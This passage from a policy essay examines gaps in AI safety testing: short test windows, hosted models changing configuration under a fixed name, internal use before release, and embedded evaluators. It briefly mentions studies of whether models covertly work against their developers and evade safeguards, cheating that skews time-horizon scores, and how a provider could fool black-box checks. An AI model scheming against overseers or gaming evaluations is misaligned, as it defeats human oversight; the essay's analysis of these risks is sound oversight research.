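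OpenAI released at least four models from February to September 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), or about one every ten weeks. The EU code's example of 20 business days for one risk would take up two-fifths of the 50 business days between versions, and the full 30 calendar days under Trump's June 2026 order would take up slightly more. A single team testing for the code's four compulsory risks in turn, at 20 business days each, would need 80 business days and would still be working when the next version arrived.

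Extra teams and automation can speed up some tests, but neither helps much with work such as the eight-week laboratory trial of novices. Developers also keep training a model until shortly before launch. If outsiders start testing four weeks before launch, the company must either stop changing the model or let them test an unfinished version. Companies in a race will probably let them test an unfinished version.

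### Which model did the test cover?

A model can also change after its release without changing its name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a name such as GPT-4o refers to a combination of weights, system prompts, filters, settings and hardware, and that the company can alter any of these. A safety finding about a hosted AI model often cannot be tied to an exact version, unlike a security report on conventional software.

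For example, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, but the model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. It also remains unclear which version of xAI's Grok produced the sexualised images that caused a scandal, and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

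To find out how common such changes are, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months. They used the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI supplies with a model's answers to identify the configuration that produced them. None of the names kept a stable enough configuration, including those that referred to a dated, supposedly fixed version. A changed fingerprint does not show that the model became more dangerous, since the company may only have updated its servers, but an outsider cannot tell whether the change was harmless or important.

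The laws mostly leave that distinction to the developer. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and China requires a new assessment after an important update. Suppose a company tests and releases a chatbot with a strict filter for weapons questions, then loosens the filter because customers complain about refusals. The company could argue that it hasn't modified the model because the weights are the same. But users can now get answers that the testers could not. The EU's code is better suited to this case because it requires companies to revisit the report when something undermines the report's reasoning.

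Ristea and Mavroudis propose two remedies. A provider could use cryptography to prove which configuration is running, or outsiders could send the deployed model standard questions and check whether its answers still match those of the model that testers examined. Only the first method needs the provider's cooperation, but a dishonest provider that guessed the questions could defeat the second by tuning a changed model to give the old answers.

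A modest legal step would be to require developers to record which configuration each test covered. An Illinois auditor examining a year-old test could then at least tell whether it covered the product on sale. Retesting after every change would be excessive, because many updates are routine and some fix safety problems that should not have to wait for a four-week test.

### Models that companies use before release

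A pre-release test also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes inside the company. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack had no launch date to trigger a full evaluation. The state laws call for summaries of internal risks, and the EU code calls for lighter tests during development, but neither puts an outsider in the company while the work is going on.

Embedded evaluators may be the best answer to short test windows. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will get access to internal models and systems over longer periods, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

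- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training.

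These evaluators could notice a problem months before launch, and they can talk to the researchers who built the model. But OpenAI chose them and decides what access each one needs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds. The arrangement helps OpenAI meet its commitments under the White House accord, which it could abandon without a legal penalty. The European Commission is still asking experts how embedded evaluation should work. Illinois's yearly audits will mainly check compliance after the fact, and there may not be enough auditors to do them.

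The lawmakers behind the three state laws have asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which third parties would verify. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois made the request in an open letter of 4 September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments currently act, and that the pact should not replace legislation. Such a pact could start sooner than a new law, though its verifiers would need an agreed measure of progress. Time horizon is an obvious candidate, but it can depend heavily on how testers score cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.
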